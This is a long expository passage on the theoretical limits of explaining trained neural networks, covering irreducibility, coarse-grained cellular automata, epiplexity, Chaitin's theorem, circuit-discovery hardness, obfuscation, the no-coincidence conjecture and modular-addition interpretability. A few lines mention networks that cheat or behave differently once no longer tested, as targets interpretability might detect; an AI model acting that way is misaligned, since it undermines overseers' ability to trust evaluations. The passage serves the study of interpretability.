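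He does allow that every irreducible process contains what he calls pockets of computational reducibility, where shortcuts exist, and he thinks the laws of physics describe such pockets. Trained networks should have them too, but those pockets may be unrelated to anything people want to know.

Wolfram's experiments show that a search can miss a simple solution and find an obscure one instead. They are weaker evidence that the obscure solutions have no explanation, because he judged that mainly by looking at pictures of them. Thompson's evolved circuit also seemed inexplicable, but he and Layzell explained most of it after long study. The goal also matters. Lasting exactly 50 steps is an arbitrary target, and no general principle would help a system reach it. Chess and language have many regularities, and a network that learns them will usually do better than one that doesn't.

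A more basic problem with using irreducibility this way is that a process can have no shortcut and still have a clear explanation. Any method that sorts a list by comparing two items at a time needs roughly n log n comparisons for n items, but an explanation of why a sorting program works fits on a page. With a trained network, people want an explanation that covers a great many inputs at once, and irreducibility doesn't rule that out. They rarely need a faster way to get a single output, because running the network once takes little compute.

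### The argument against interpretability

*The limited upside of interpretability*, a forum post from late 2022, had already used irreducibility to argue against mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's weights and activity what algorithm it runs. The post is about future AI systems as capable as people, which would act in a complicated environment much as animals do in an ecosystem. Ecologists have argued that the dynamics of ecosystems are often irreducible. If the same is true of such an AI system, the most efficient way to find out what it will do is to run it in that exact environment, and knowing every internal detail offers no shortcut.

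The post's cautionary example is the Human Brain Project, which set out to simulate a brain from individual neurons upwards and fell far short. The post attributes this to irreducibility. However, it also quotes the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, who called the simulation "radically premature", which leaves open whether one could succeed later.

The post concedes that coarse-grained models, which ignore most of the detail, can make reliable predictions about irreducible systems. Its example is Ronald Fisher's explanation of why most sexually reproducing species have about equal numbers of sons and daughters. The prediction is precise, but it covers only one of an animal's countless traits. According to the post, coarse-grained models of AI systems will probably be just as limited.

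The first commenter took up this concession, arguing that nobody can predict AlphaZero's moves without running it, but anyone who roughly knows how it works can predict that it will win. Someone who looked inside an unfamiliar network and found that it searched ahead through possible moves and gave high values to winning positions could guess that it was good at chess without seeing it play. The commenter suggested that the details of a network's insides might allow similar predictions, such as whether it will behave differently when it is no longer being tested.

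This seems right, but AlphaZero's training selected for winning, so we should expect winning to be the easiest thing to predict. A habit that training neither rewarded nor punished might be much harder to predict.

### Coarse-graining cellular automata

Israeli and Goldenfeld used cellular automata to test whether irreducible systems have useful coarse-grained theories. They grouped the cells into blocks of N and used a fixed table, called a projection, to replace each block with a single coarse cell. They then looked for a new rule for the coarse cells. For every starting row, running the original rule for N steps and then projecting had to give exactly the same row as projecting first and then running the new rule for one step.

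Rule 146 is a good example, because it looks random and may well be irreducible. Under this rule, a cell becomes 1 if the three cells are 111, 100 or 001, and otherwise becomes 0. Take blocks of three, and make a coarse cell 1 only if all three of its cells are 1. Nine 1s in a row then develop like this:

| Step | Rule 146, in blocks of three | Coarse cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 111 111 111 000 | 0 1 1 1 0 |
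| 1 | 001 011 111 110 100 | |
| 2 | 010 001 111 100 010 | |
| 3 | 101 010 111 010 101 | 0 0 1 0 0 |

One step of Rule 128 also turns 01110 into 00100. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld found that Rule 128 gives the right coarse row from any start. So a rule whose future anyone can calculate describes how solid black regions shrink under Rule 146. But it leaves out the complicated pattern around them, which made Rule 146 look irreducible.

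Israeli and Goldenfeld tried every projection onto two values for blocks of up to four cells. A block of four has 2^16 − 2, or 65,534, such projections. For larger blocks, they used a second method that merges two block patterns into one and then makes any further mergers the condition requires. Altogether, they found coarse-grained versions of 240 of the 256 rules.

The count makes the result look stronger than it is, because many of the 240 rules were simple to begin with and some of the coarse-grained versions predict very little. Rule 110, the only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew had been proved irreducible, reduces to Rule 0, which turns every cell to 0 in one step. This works because Rule 110 never produces the sequence 01010. If a coarse cell is 1 for that sequence and 0 for every other block of five, the coarse row is all 0s after one step and stays that way. The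 prediction is correct but of little use. Other coarse-grained versions of Rule 110 keep more of its behaviour, but they are still complicated. With blocks of 12, Israeli and Goldenfeld could drop 1,131 of the 4,096 possible block patterns without affecting the rule's long-run behaviour.

Some of the coarse-grained rules are more informative. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic, in which a car moves forward if the space in front of it is empty. Grouping cells into blocks of two gives a coarse-grained rule with three values, which roughly correspond to empty road, flowing traffic and a jam. This rule describes how jams grow and clear without tracking individual cars.

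Israeli and Goldenfeld's method failed on Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and on their mirror images and colour reversals, 16 rules in all. Rule 30 is the most famous candidate for irreducibility. They suspected that the failures were due to limited computing power, and argued that almost every automaton should have a coarse-grained version at a large enough scale. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) remarks that the approach doesn't seem to reveal much about Rule 30. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) used a faster search to check every reduction of one elementary rule to another with blocks of up to seven cells. They found 56 new reductions but none for the 16 rules, and left open whether any exist.

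Irreducibility therefore doesn't rule out an exact short theory of some of a system's behaviour. This agrees with Wolfram's loophole, as does the Rule 110 result, in which the shortcut isn't useful. Israeli and Goldenfeld searched for any projection that worked, but someone studying a trained network starts with a particular question, such as whether it will cheat, and needs a coarse-grained theory that answers that question.

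### Structure for an observer with limited time

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of structure that takes the observer's computing time into account. They call it epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". It adds a time limit T to the two-part code of a model plus corrections. Among all the programs P that give probabilities for the data X and finish within T steps, they choose the one that makes this total smallest:

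|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

|P| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the average length of the corrections. The epiplexity is the length of the winning program. The corrections that remain are the time-bounded entropy, which is the part that looks random to an observer with that much time.

Finzi and colleagues tried this on cellular automata. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to look at a row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later:

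| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | periodic | low | low |
| 30 | seems random | high | low |
| 54 | moving structures that collide | medium | high |

Rules 15, 30 and 54 are equally short, and an observer with enough time could run any of them. With limited time, the networks learned Rule 15 almost at once and made no progress on Rule 30. On Rule 54 they kept improving slowly as they picked up more of its structure.

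In a second experiment, some networks had to predict the row 64 steps ahead under Rule 54 directly, while others wrote out 16 of the rows leading up to it, including the last. At first, more computing power led to longer models, presumably because the networks learned about more kinds of moving structure and what happens when they collide. Past a certain point, the networks that worked through the rows did better, and the epiplexity suddenly dropped. Finzi and colleagues think that these networks had learned the short rule itself and now had enough computing power to run it.

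So the best theory of a system can be longer for someone with less time to compute. A person who can't run Rule 54 for enough steps needs a catalogue of its moving structures, even if she knows the rule. Chess players can't search every line of play, so they likewise rely on a large stock of openings, tactics and rough values for the pieces.

Nobody can search through every program, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from training. Their simplest estimate adds up, over the training tokens, how far a network's loss is above its final value. If the loss averages 6 bits per token over the first 1,000 tokens and 4 bits over the next 1,000, then stays at 3, the estimate is 3,000 + 1,000 = 4,000 bits. They admit that this method isn't rigorous. The result is usually several times higher than their estimate from requential coding, although the two tend to rank datasets in a similar order.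 They have proved little about how large epiplexity can get. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, it grows for some data at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, which is a very slow rate.

Epiplexity measures what an observer can learn from data. In these experiments, the observer is a neural network. A high value shows that there was a lot of structure to learn, but people may still be unable to read that structure in the network's weights. Finzi and colleagues have not measured the epiplexity of a trained network's own behaviour, which would come closer to measuring how long a usable theory of the network has to be.

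*Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, points out that the epiplexity of simulated data can collapse once the learner has the simulator's code. That depends on whether the learner has enough computing time to run the code. AlphaZero's recipe, for example, doesn't help someone who lacks the thousands of hours of computing time it requires.

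## What can be proved about the absence of a short theory

AlphaZero's weights have a short recipe, though it takes thousands of hours to run. A simple counting argument proves that most files of the same size have no short description. But nobody can prove that a particular file's shortest description is longer than a certain limit.

### Counting short programs

The count that rules out short programs for most records of coin flips applies to files of any kind. At most one file in 2^c has a program that saves c bits or more, so with c = 20 it is at most one in 1,048,576. (This assumes that every program has to mark its own end, as the usual definition of K requires. Without that rule there are more usable programs, and the limit is one in 2^(c−1).)

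Larger savings are much rarer. A network with a million 16-bit weights fills a file of 16 million bits. To shorten it by 1 per cent, a program has to save 160,000 bits, which is possible for at most one file in 2^160,000.

Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, applies the count to algorithms. He defines an algorithm as a diagram of steps with a named operation on each arrow. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers needs only a small loop, and many different programs implement it. One could also call a network an algorithm by drawing a diagram with every matrix written out, but Seiller objects that such a diagram isn't informative, so he asks for a succinct algorithm. Its size is at most f(n) for a program of size n, where f(n)/n shrinks towards zero as n grows. If f(n) is the square root of n, a succinct algorithm for a program of a million symbols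 has at most 1,000 symbols. Seiller states that the share of programs with a succinct algorithm tends to zero as programs get longer, and says this follows immediately from standard counting arguments.

It does follow if there is a fixed procedure for turning each algorithm into a program, a condition he mentions just before the result. Without that condition, any number of programs could implement the same algorithm. Under his basic definitions, every program implements a one-step algorithm whose only step is to run that program.

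Seiller's conclusion about networks concerns "generic parameter configurations", meaning typical settings of the weights. Trained weights are not typical, because training changes random weights until the network does something that almost no random network does. If AlphaZero's weights take 100 megabytes and its recipe takes 100 kilobytes, at most one in 2^799,200,000 files of that size can be produced by a program that short, and AlphaZero's file is one of them. The rarity of short descriptions among all possible files is no evidence that a file selected for being useful lacks one.

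A network's behaviour can have a short theory even if its weights are incompressible. Suppose someone fills every layer except the last with random numbers and sets the last layer to zero. The weights are almost entirely incompressible, but the network always outputs zero.

### The price of a completely faithful explanation

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a bound that holds for every AI system, trained or not. They call an explanation completely faithful if someone can use it to calculate, as precisely as they like, the probability that the system will give any answer y to any question x. Write Q(y|x) for that probability, and C(y|x) for the length of the shortest program that turns x into y. Apart from a constant and a term that grows only logarithmically,

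length of explanation + log₂ 1/Q(y|x) ≥ C(y|x)

The proof uses a two-part code. The explanation gives the probability Q(y|x) of every answer y to a question x, so log₂ 1/Q(y|x) further bits are enough to specify the actual answer. Together, the explanation and those bits form a program that turns x into y, so their combined length is at least that of the shortest such program. Suppose the shortest program that produces a good answer from the question is 5,000 bits long. If the system gives that answer a probability of 1 in 2^1,000, specifying it takes 1,000 bits, so a completely faithful explanation needs at least about 4,000 bits.

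Suzuki and Wang conclude that in a complex environment an AI system can't both perform well and have a completely faithful explanation that people can understand. The inequality is sound, but it supports this conclusion less strongly than it may seem. C(y|x) is never much greater than the length of y, because a program can simply print y. So for a 500-word chatbot answer, the bound never requires an explanation much longer than 500 words. Applying the same reasoning to a million questions at once could give a stronger bound, but only if the million answers have no short common source. Suzuki and Wang admit that there is little hope of calculating their complexity measure in practice, and that they ignore running time.

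Their result also does not rule out compressed theories, which have to answer only the questions people ask. They recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining the parts of a system's behaviour that matter. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) cites a similar "Complexity Gap Theorem", under which any explanation much simpler than a model must fail on some inputs. But a theory that fails on some inputs may still be a good one, as Newton's mechanics is.

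### Chaitin's incompleteness theorem

Nearly all long strings have no short program, but Chaitin showed in the early 1970s that it is impossible to prove that a particular string has no program shorter than a given length, once that length passes a certain limit.

Chaitin's proof resembles a paradox that Bertrand Russell credited to G. G. Berry, an Oxford librarian. The phrase "the smallest whole number that nobody can name in fewer than twenty words" seems to name that number in thirteen words. The paradox depends on the vagueness of "name", so Chaitin replaced naming a number with printing a string, and "nobody can" with "there is a proof that no short program can".

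Suppose a mathematician has a fixed set of axioms and wants to prove that K(x) > 20,000 for some string x. We can write a program that lists every possible proof in order of length, checks each one, prints the first x for which it finds a proof that K(x) > 20,000, and stops. Say this program, including the axioms, a proof checker and the number 20,000, is 10,050 bits long. If the search succeeds, a 10,050-bit program prints a string that was proved to need more than 20,000 bits, so the proved statement is false. If only true statements can be proved from the axioms, the search never succeeds, and the axioms can't be used to prove that any string's complexity exceeds 20,000 bits.

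The same argument works for any length L greater than the length of the search program. Writing a larger L into the program adds only about log₂ L bits, so once L is past the limit, the program stays shorter than L. Adding new axioms raises the limit by only about as many bits as they contain. With the figures above, a network of 2,000 weights at 16 bits each, or 32,000 bits, is large enough that its complexity could exceed any value provable from the axioms.

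People can show that a short theory exists by producing a short program, running it and comparing its output with the string x. They can even search for one mechanically, by running all programs in parallel and recording the length of the shortest that has printed x so far. The recorded length eventually reaches K(x), but nobody can know in general when it has, because a shorter program that will print x may still be running. Chaitin's theorem strengthens Marr's warning about theories that nobody has found, because if a long enough string has no short program, reasoning from fixed axioms cannot prove that it has none.

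The theorem also covers tables of answers, because they are strings. If someone records a network's replies to a million yes-or-no questions, nobody can prove that the shortest program for printing the list is longer than the limit, L. The limit still applies if the program need not be perfectly accurate. Suppose there were a proof that every program which gets 95 per cent of some table right is longer than L. A search program shorter than L could find that proof and print the whole table correctly, which would contradict the proof.

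There can still be very good evidence without proof. Someone who tosses a fair coin a million times can be almost certain that the record's complexity is above 999,980 bits, because very few records of that length have lower complexity. But this relies on knowing that the record came from a fair coin. Nobody has comparable grounds for thinking that the weights of a trained network are random, and researchers have to measure how much information those weights hold.

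Chaitin's theorem concerns programs of every kind, with no limit on how long they run. If we restrict the kind of description, proofs often become possible. For example, we can show that no program of up to L bits prints x within a million steps by running every such program for a million steps. This always finishes, although for L = 100 there are about 2^101 programs to try.

In some restricted languages, proving that a rule has no short theory requires no search. Consider a rule that takes n switches and answers "yes" if an odd number are on. Suppose the theory must be a list of cases, each giving the positions of one or more switches, and the answer is "yes" whenever any case applies. A case that leaves out a switch can't be right, because flipping that switch changes the correct answer but not whether the case applies. So each case has to include every switch and covers only one arrangement.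 There are 2^(n−1) arrangements with an odd number on, so 20 switches need 524,288 cases. The rule therefore has no short theory in this form, although a program can apply it in one line by going through the switches and changing its answer each time one is on.

### Strings with no simple model

Algorithmic statistics, which grew out of a suggestion Kolmogorov made in the 1970s, separates the structure in a string from noise such as the results of coin flips. A model is a finite set S that contains the string x. A two-part code then describes x with K(S) bits for the set and log₂|S| bits to pick x out of it, where |S| is the number of strings in the set.

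Suppose someone tosses a coin 1,000 times and writes each result down twice, making a string of 2,000 bits. If the model is the set of all 2,000-bit strings, describing it takes very few bits, but picking out the right string takes another 2,000. If the model is the set of 2,000-bit strings in which every bit is written twice, describing it takes slightly more bits, but picking out the right string takes only 1,000. If the model is the set that contains only this string, describing it takes about 1,000 bits, and no more are needed to pick the string out.

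Kolmogorov's structure function records the best choice for each budget α:

h_x(α) = min { log₂|S| : x is in S and K(S) ≤ α }

For the doubled string, the smallest possible log₂|S| is 2,000 at first, falls to 1,000 once the budget is large enough to include the rule that every bit appears twice, and then falls by about one for each extra bit of budget. A model S is good if its total, K(S) + log₂|S|, is close to K(x). The sophistication of x is roughly the length of its shortest good model. It is very small for both the doubled string and an ordinary record of coin flips.

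In 1983 Alexander Shen proved that some strings have no simple good model. Such a string can be fairly compressible, but every good model of it is about as complex as the string itself. Here is one way to construct an example 3,000 bits long.

Programs of less than 1,000 bits can list fewer than 2^1,000 different sets. Those sets with at most 2^2,000 members together contain fewer than 2^3,000 strings, so at least one string of 3,000 bits is in none of them. If x is the first such string in numerical order, any model of x with less than 1,000 bits has more than 2^2,000 members, and so leaves more than 2,000 bits unexplained.

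But x has a description of only about 1,000 bits. To find x, we only need to know how many of the programs under 1,000 bits ever stop, a number that takes at most 1,000 bits to write. We run them all until that many have stopped, collect the sets they listed, and look for the first string that isn't in any of them. So K(x) is about 1,000 bits, while every simpler model gives a total of at least 2,000. A good model of x therefore has to contain almost all the information in x.

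This is closer to what Marr meant by a Type 2 theory than a record of coin flips is, because x has about 1,000 bits of structure that can't be summarised, whereas the coin flips have no structure to explain. However, nobody could make x in practice, because running all those programs would take unimaginably long. Mathematicians have also proved that strings like x are very unlikely to come out of any simple random process. When a short program that always finishes uses coin flips to produce a string, "a typical output of this program" is very probably a good model of that string.

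Training with a random seed is a process of this sort, provided that the data are also short. So for AlphaZero, the good model that algorithmic statistics provides is the training recipe, which is too slow to use. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, suggests a way round this. It proposes a series of programs for AlphaZero, starting with the short one that trains it, in which each program is longer than the last but takes less time. Together these might express the network's structure. The author calls much of this line of research half-baked, because the Center doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example.

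### Rice's theorem and its limits

Even when a short theory exists, people still have to find it. They can't rely on a general method that reads any program and reports what it does, because no such method can exist.

No checker can correctly report, for every program, whether it ever prints "yes". If one could, we could use it to find out whether any given program Q stops. We would write a new program that runs Q with its output hidden and then prints "yes", so that it prints "yes" exactly when Q stops. But Turing proved that no checker can determine, for every program, whether it stops. In 1953 Henry Rice showed that the same limit applies to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

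A checker can still be right about many programs. Rice's theorem also doesn't apply directly to a network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Such a network always finishes and has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle we could try them all. A network that reads black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels has 2^784 possible inputs, or about 10^236. A language model that could write and reread its own text without limit would be closer to the programs the theorem covers.

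For finite systems, researchers therefore ask how fast the work grows with size n. They usually count a problem as manageable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows like n² or n³, say, rather than 2^n. A problem is in NP if people can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, as they can with a completed sudoku grid. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists think no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. For a problem in coNP, people can quickly check the evidence for a "no" answer.

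Whether two circuits always agree is a coNP question, because a single input on which they differ proves they don't. *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete* (Jordan, 2013) shows that the question is as hard as any in coNP even for reversible circuits, in which no step loses information. Engineers nevertheless check circuits for equivalence with software that many chip-design packages include. The theorem limits what such software can do on the hardest cases, which engineers may rarely meet.

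### Finding circuits in networks

Many mechanistic interpretability researchers look for a circuit, a small set of a network's units that produces some behaviour on its own. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) worked out how hard this search is for multilayer perceptrons, plain layered networks that also form part of transformers.

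One problem Adolfi and colleagues study is finding a circuit, within a size limit, that gives the same output as the whole network on a single input. They prove that this problem is NP-complete. A network with 1,000 units has about 3 × 10^41 possible sets of 20, which is too many to try. If the circuit has to match the network on every input, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which researchers think is harder still.

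| Task | For one input | For every input |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit of limited size that suffices alone | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find a few units whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Check that removing up to k units from a given set changes nothing | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Find a circuit that suffices, of any size, and one unit it can't lose | polynomial time | unknown |

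(An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and coNP-hard means the same for coNP.)

The difficulty remains even in shallow networks. Accepting a circuit somewhat larger than the smallest doesn't remove it either, since Adolfi and colleagues show that several kinds of approximation are also too hard. But checking redundancy becomes manageable when the given set of units is small.

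The last task in the table is easy for a single input. We can remove units one by one until the output changes. The circuit we had before the last removal still produces the same output, but it needs the unit we removed last. Thompson's program pruned his evolved chip in a similar way. According to Adolfi and colleagues, popular software for finding circuits in networks also removes one component at a time, so it is well suited to this easier task. The circuit it finds may contain many units that don't matter, and it may fail on untested inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this explains why circuits that look right in experiments often turn out not to match the network elsewhere.

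That explanation is plausible, although the theorems concern the worst case. Such a proof typically builds a network that encodes a hard logic puzzle, and training may rarely produce anything like it. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, but think the evidence so far is against it. Their result that the one-input problem is NP-complete is also partly encouraging, because people can translate the problem into a standard logic problem that well-developed programs can often solve in practice.

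Finding the smallest circuit also differs from finding a short theory. A thousand units that all do the same simple job have a short theory but may not contain a small circuit, and a researcher could find a circuit of 20 units without understanding how it works.

### Obfuscation

Cryptographers can deliberately hide a short description of data. A stream cipher stretches a secret 256-bit key into millions of bits that look random. The cipher and the key together are a short description of those bits, but for a good cipher, nobody knows a way to find the key much faster than trying the 2^256 possibilities.

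Program obfuscation applies a similar idea to code. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs but is extremely hard to analyse. The best-studied kind, indistinguishability obfuscation, guarantees that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, no polynomial-time algorithm can determine which of them an obfuscated copy came from. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to construct it from well-studied assumptions, though the method is far too slow for ordinary use.

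So a program can have a clear explanation a page long and also an obfuscated copy, where no efficient analysis can tell whether the copy was made from the clear version or from a tangled one of the same size. Someone who runs the copy may still work out that it sorts lists, for instance, but she would then have a theory of its behaviour, not of its mechanism. She would probably also miss it if the program did something different on one very rare input.

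The Alignment Research Center describes the guarantee more strongly, saying that an efficient observer can learn nothing from the finished code except how it behaves. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. The weaker guarantee is still enough to show that a program can have a short account that no efficient analysis of the finished code will recover.

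There is no particular reason to think ordinary training obfuscates a network in this way. The Center worries about the possibility because it wants methods that work in the worst case. It proposes watching the network during training and recording each piece of structure as it forms, instead of analysing only the finished weights.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Center's researchers also think that a network's striking behaviour must have some explanation in its weights. They start from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that if an outrageous coincidence seems to happen in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11 per cent rather than 10 per cent of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect somebody to be able to explain why.

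The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. Let C be a circuit that turns every string of 3n bits into another string of 3n bits, with different inputs always giving different outputs. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a checking program V, which runs in polynomial time and reads a circuit C and a string of advice π, such that:

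- for every circuit C with property P, there is a π whose length is polynomial in the size of C and for which V(C, π) = 1;
- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

The advice π serves as an explanation. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has property P because an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones. In this case, π could be the statement that the circuit flips all of the last n bits.

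The case n = 20 shows why property P would be an outrageous coincidence. There are 2^40 inputs that end in 20 zeros, and if the circuit scrambles its input thoroughly, each has about one chance in 2^20 of giving an output that ends the same way. We should therefore expect about a million such outputs. The chance of getting none is about e^(−1,048,576), or one in 10^455,000. The Center suggests building random circuits from n² layers of n gates, which allows at most about 10^70,000 circuits for n = 20, so we shouldn't expect even one of them to have the property by luck. Some do have it, such as the circuit that flips every bit, which suggests that they have it for a reason.

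The calculation treats the circuit as a random shuffle of all possible strings. Cryptographers believe that deep random reversible circuits are very hard to distinguish from such a shuffle, but they haven't proved it. Jacob Hilton of the Center says that if more than a tiny share of random circuits turned out to have property P, the Center would have to abandon the conjecture. The conjecture also has some experimental support, since small circuits with the property have tended to have it for an obvious reason, though large circuits may be different.

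The Alignment Research Center tried simpler versions first. In one, the coincidence was that a circuit always outputs 1. But many random circuits give the same output for every input, so this isn't much of a coincidence. A checker could also accept a circuit after testing a few random inputs, without any explanation. The center admits that some shortcut might make the current version true for an equally uninteresting reason.

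If the figure were 100 per cent instead of 99, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false. The weaker figure lets V accept some circuits that lack property P. For example, a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the rest has roughly a 37 per cent chance of having the property. V may have to accept every circuit of this type, because nothing else distinguishes the ones that have the property.

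The forum post *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* argues that the weaker figure may not make the conjecture much safer. Under an extra assumption, the post shows how to turn any V that works into a stricter one, and repeating this makes the share of circuits that V wrongly accepts as small as anyone likes. That brings the conjecture closer to NP = coNP, and the author is inclined to think it false. But each round can make V much slower. If each round squares the bound on V's running time, ten rounds raise that bound to the power of 1,024. So the strict version may be much less like a practical proof of NP = coNP than it first appears.

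Nobody is likely to settle the question soon. Refuting the conjecture would also solve one of the hardest open problems in computer science, by showing that NP and coNP differ. If the conjecture is true, the Center expects that it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because they probably don't rule out that some circuit has property P by chance. The conjecture would then be true but unprovable from them, as in Chaitin's result.

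Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't guarantee a compressed theory. It implies that an explanation exists and that a computer can check it, but provides no way to find one. The Alignment Research Center thinks π need be only slightly longer than the circuit it explains, so π could still be the longer of the two. For a neural network, the surprising property would be how well it does on its training data compared with a random network. The Center's *Competing with sampling* says that an explanation of this could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, but the researchers want to give it to an algorithm rather than a person.

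In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) take a first step towards a version of the conjecture for neural networks. They are agnostic about whether the conjecture is true, but would count its truth as evidence that rare behaviours leave structure people can detect. If it is false, they would expect inscrutable circuits to be common, including inside AI models.

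To state the conjecture for networks, Dunbar and Aaronson need random networks whose outputs for different inputs are nearly independent, as with random reversible circuits. They find that very wide networks meet this condition if the function each unit applies to its total isn't a straight line and has an average of zero when its inputs follow a bell curve. The common function that turns negative numbers into zero fails because its average is about 0.4. With that function, the outputs for different inputs become more alike as layers are added, so a pattern that all of them share wouldn't be surprising. Subtracting the average from the function fixes this. The rare property they suggest for the conjecture is that no input in a given set produces an output made up entirely of negative numbers. It isn't known whether every network with that property has an explanation that a computer could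 check.

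## How far small trained networks have been explained

Theorems about all possible networks don't show how hard it is to explain the ones people train, so researchers have trained very small networks on simple puzzles and tried to work out from the weights how the networks solve them. Their best-known success is a network with roughly 226,000 weights, but nobody has yet fully explained another with only 432.

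### Addition on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a small transformer trained to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For 100 and 20, the answer is 7. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It quickly memorised those pairs but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it became almost perfect on the others too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

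The task works like a clock, on which three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Each hour is 30 degrees, so we can add hours by adding angles: 300 + 90 = 390, which is the same direction as 30. A network has no protractor, but training can give each number the coordinates of a point on a circle, which are the cosine and sine of its angle. Two identities from school trigonometry then add the angles:

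cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

10 o'clock has coordinates 0.5 and −0.87, and 3 o'clock has coordinates 0 and 1. The identities give 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which are the coordinates of 1 o'clock. The network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and this point. So 1 o'clock scores 1, its neighbours score 0.87, and 7 o'clock scores −1.

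With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours are only 3.2 degrees apart, so the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network avoids such narrow margins by using five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On a circle with frequency k, each number sits k places further round than the one before. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores a total of 5, and the numbers one above and one below it score about −2.

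Nanda and colleagues had good evidence for this account. A sum of five cosines explains 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. When they replaced the scores with this formula, the loss on unseen pairs fell to about a fifth. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, but removing all the others slightly improved it. They also found that the circles formed gradually, well before the sudden improvement, which came when a steady pressure towards small weights removed what the network had memorised.

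This is a compressed theory, since it replaces 226,000 weights with two identities and a few numbers. It is also close to Marr's example of a Type 1 theory, the Fourier transform, which also works with frequencies.

### Clocks and pizzas

The identities require the network to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other. A transformer can do this with attention, the part that controls how much each input contributes to the result. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues fixed the attention so that training couldn't change it. The network still learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59.

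Zhong and colleagues concluded that the network averages the two points instead. On a 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies towards 2. So does the point halfway between 12 and 4, though it is nearer the centre. The point halfway between 7 and 9 lies towards 8, directly opposite 2. On the clock, all these pairs add up to 4, and their midpoints all lie on the line through 2 and 8, so the network can find the answer from the line the midpoint falls on. The researchers called this the pizza algorithm, because the regions around the lines look like slices, and the original algorithm the clock.

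The pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre of the clock, but their sums are 8 and 10. A network that uses this algorithm should therefore have lower scores for pairs that are nearly opposite. The network with fixed attention showed this pattern, and on each of its circles the pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation, compared with 75 per cent for the clock formula. With only one circle left, the network got 32.8 per cent of pairs right. With three, it got 91.4 per cent, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. A network with ordinary attention seemed to use the clock algorithm.

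In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that both networks use the same algorithm. They downloaded Zhong's trained networks and studied the units of each frequency as a group. In both networks, the points formed the filled disc that averaging produces, not the circle that the clock requires. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave nearly the same result with either kind of attention. They conclude that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". Their proof assumes that every unit in the first layer follows a simple formula that real units follow only approximately.

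McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose a single description of all these networks. It starts from the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to use in this way, but a unit with a given frequency still responds to a group of numbers that lie close together on its circle, which gives similar but rougher information. McCracken and colleagues predicted that the number of frequencies a network needs grows like the logarithm of the number it divides by, and their measurements agree.

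Nanda's formula for the scores still holds, but these revisions changed the account of how the network computes them. An explanation can therefore predict a network's behaviour very well and still be wrong about a step of the mechanism.

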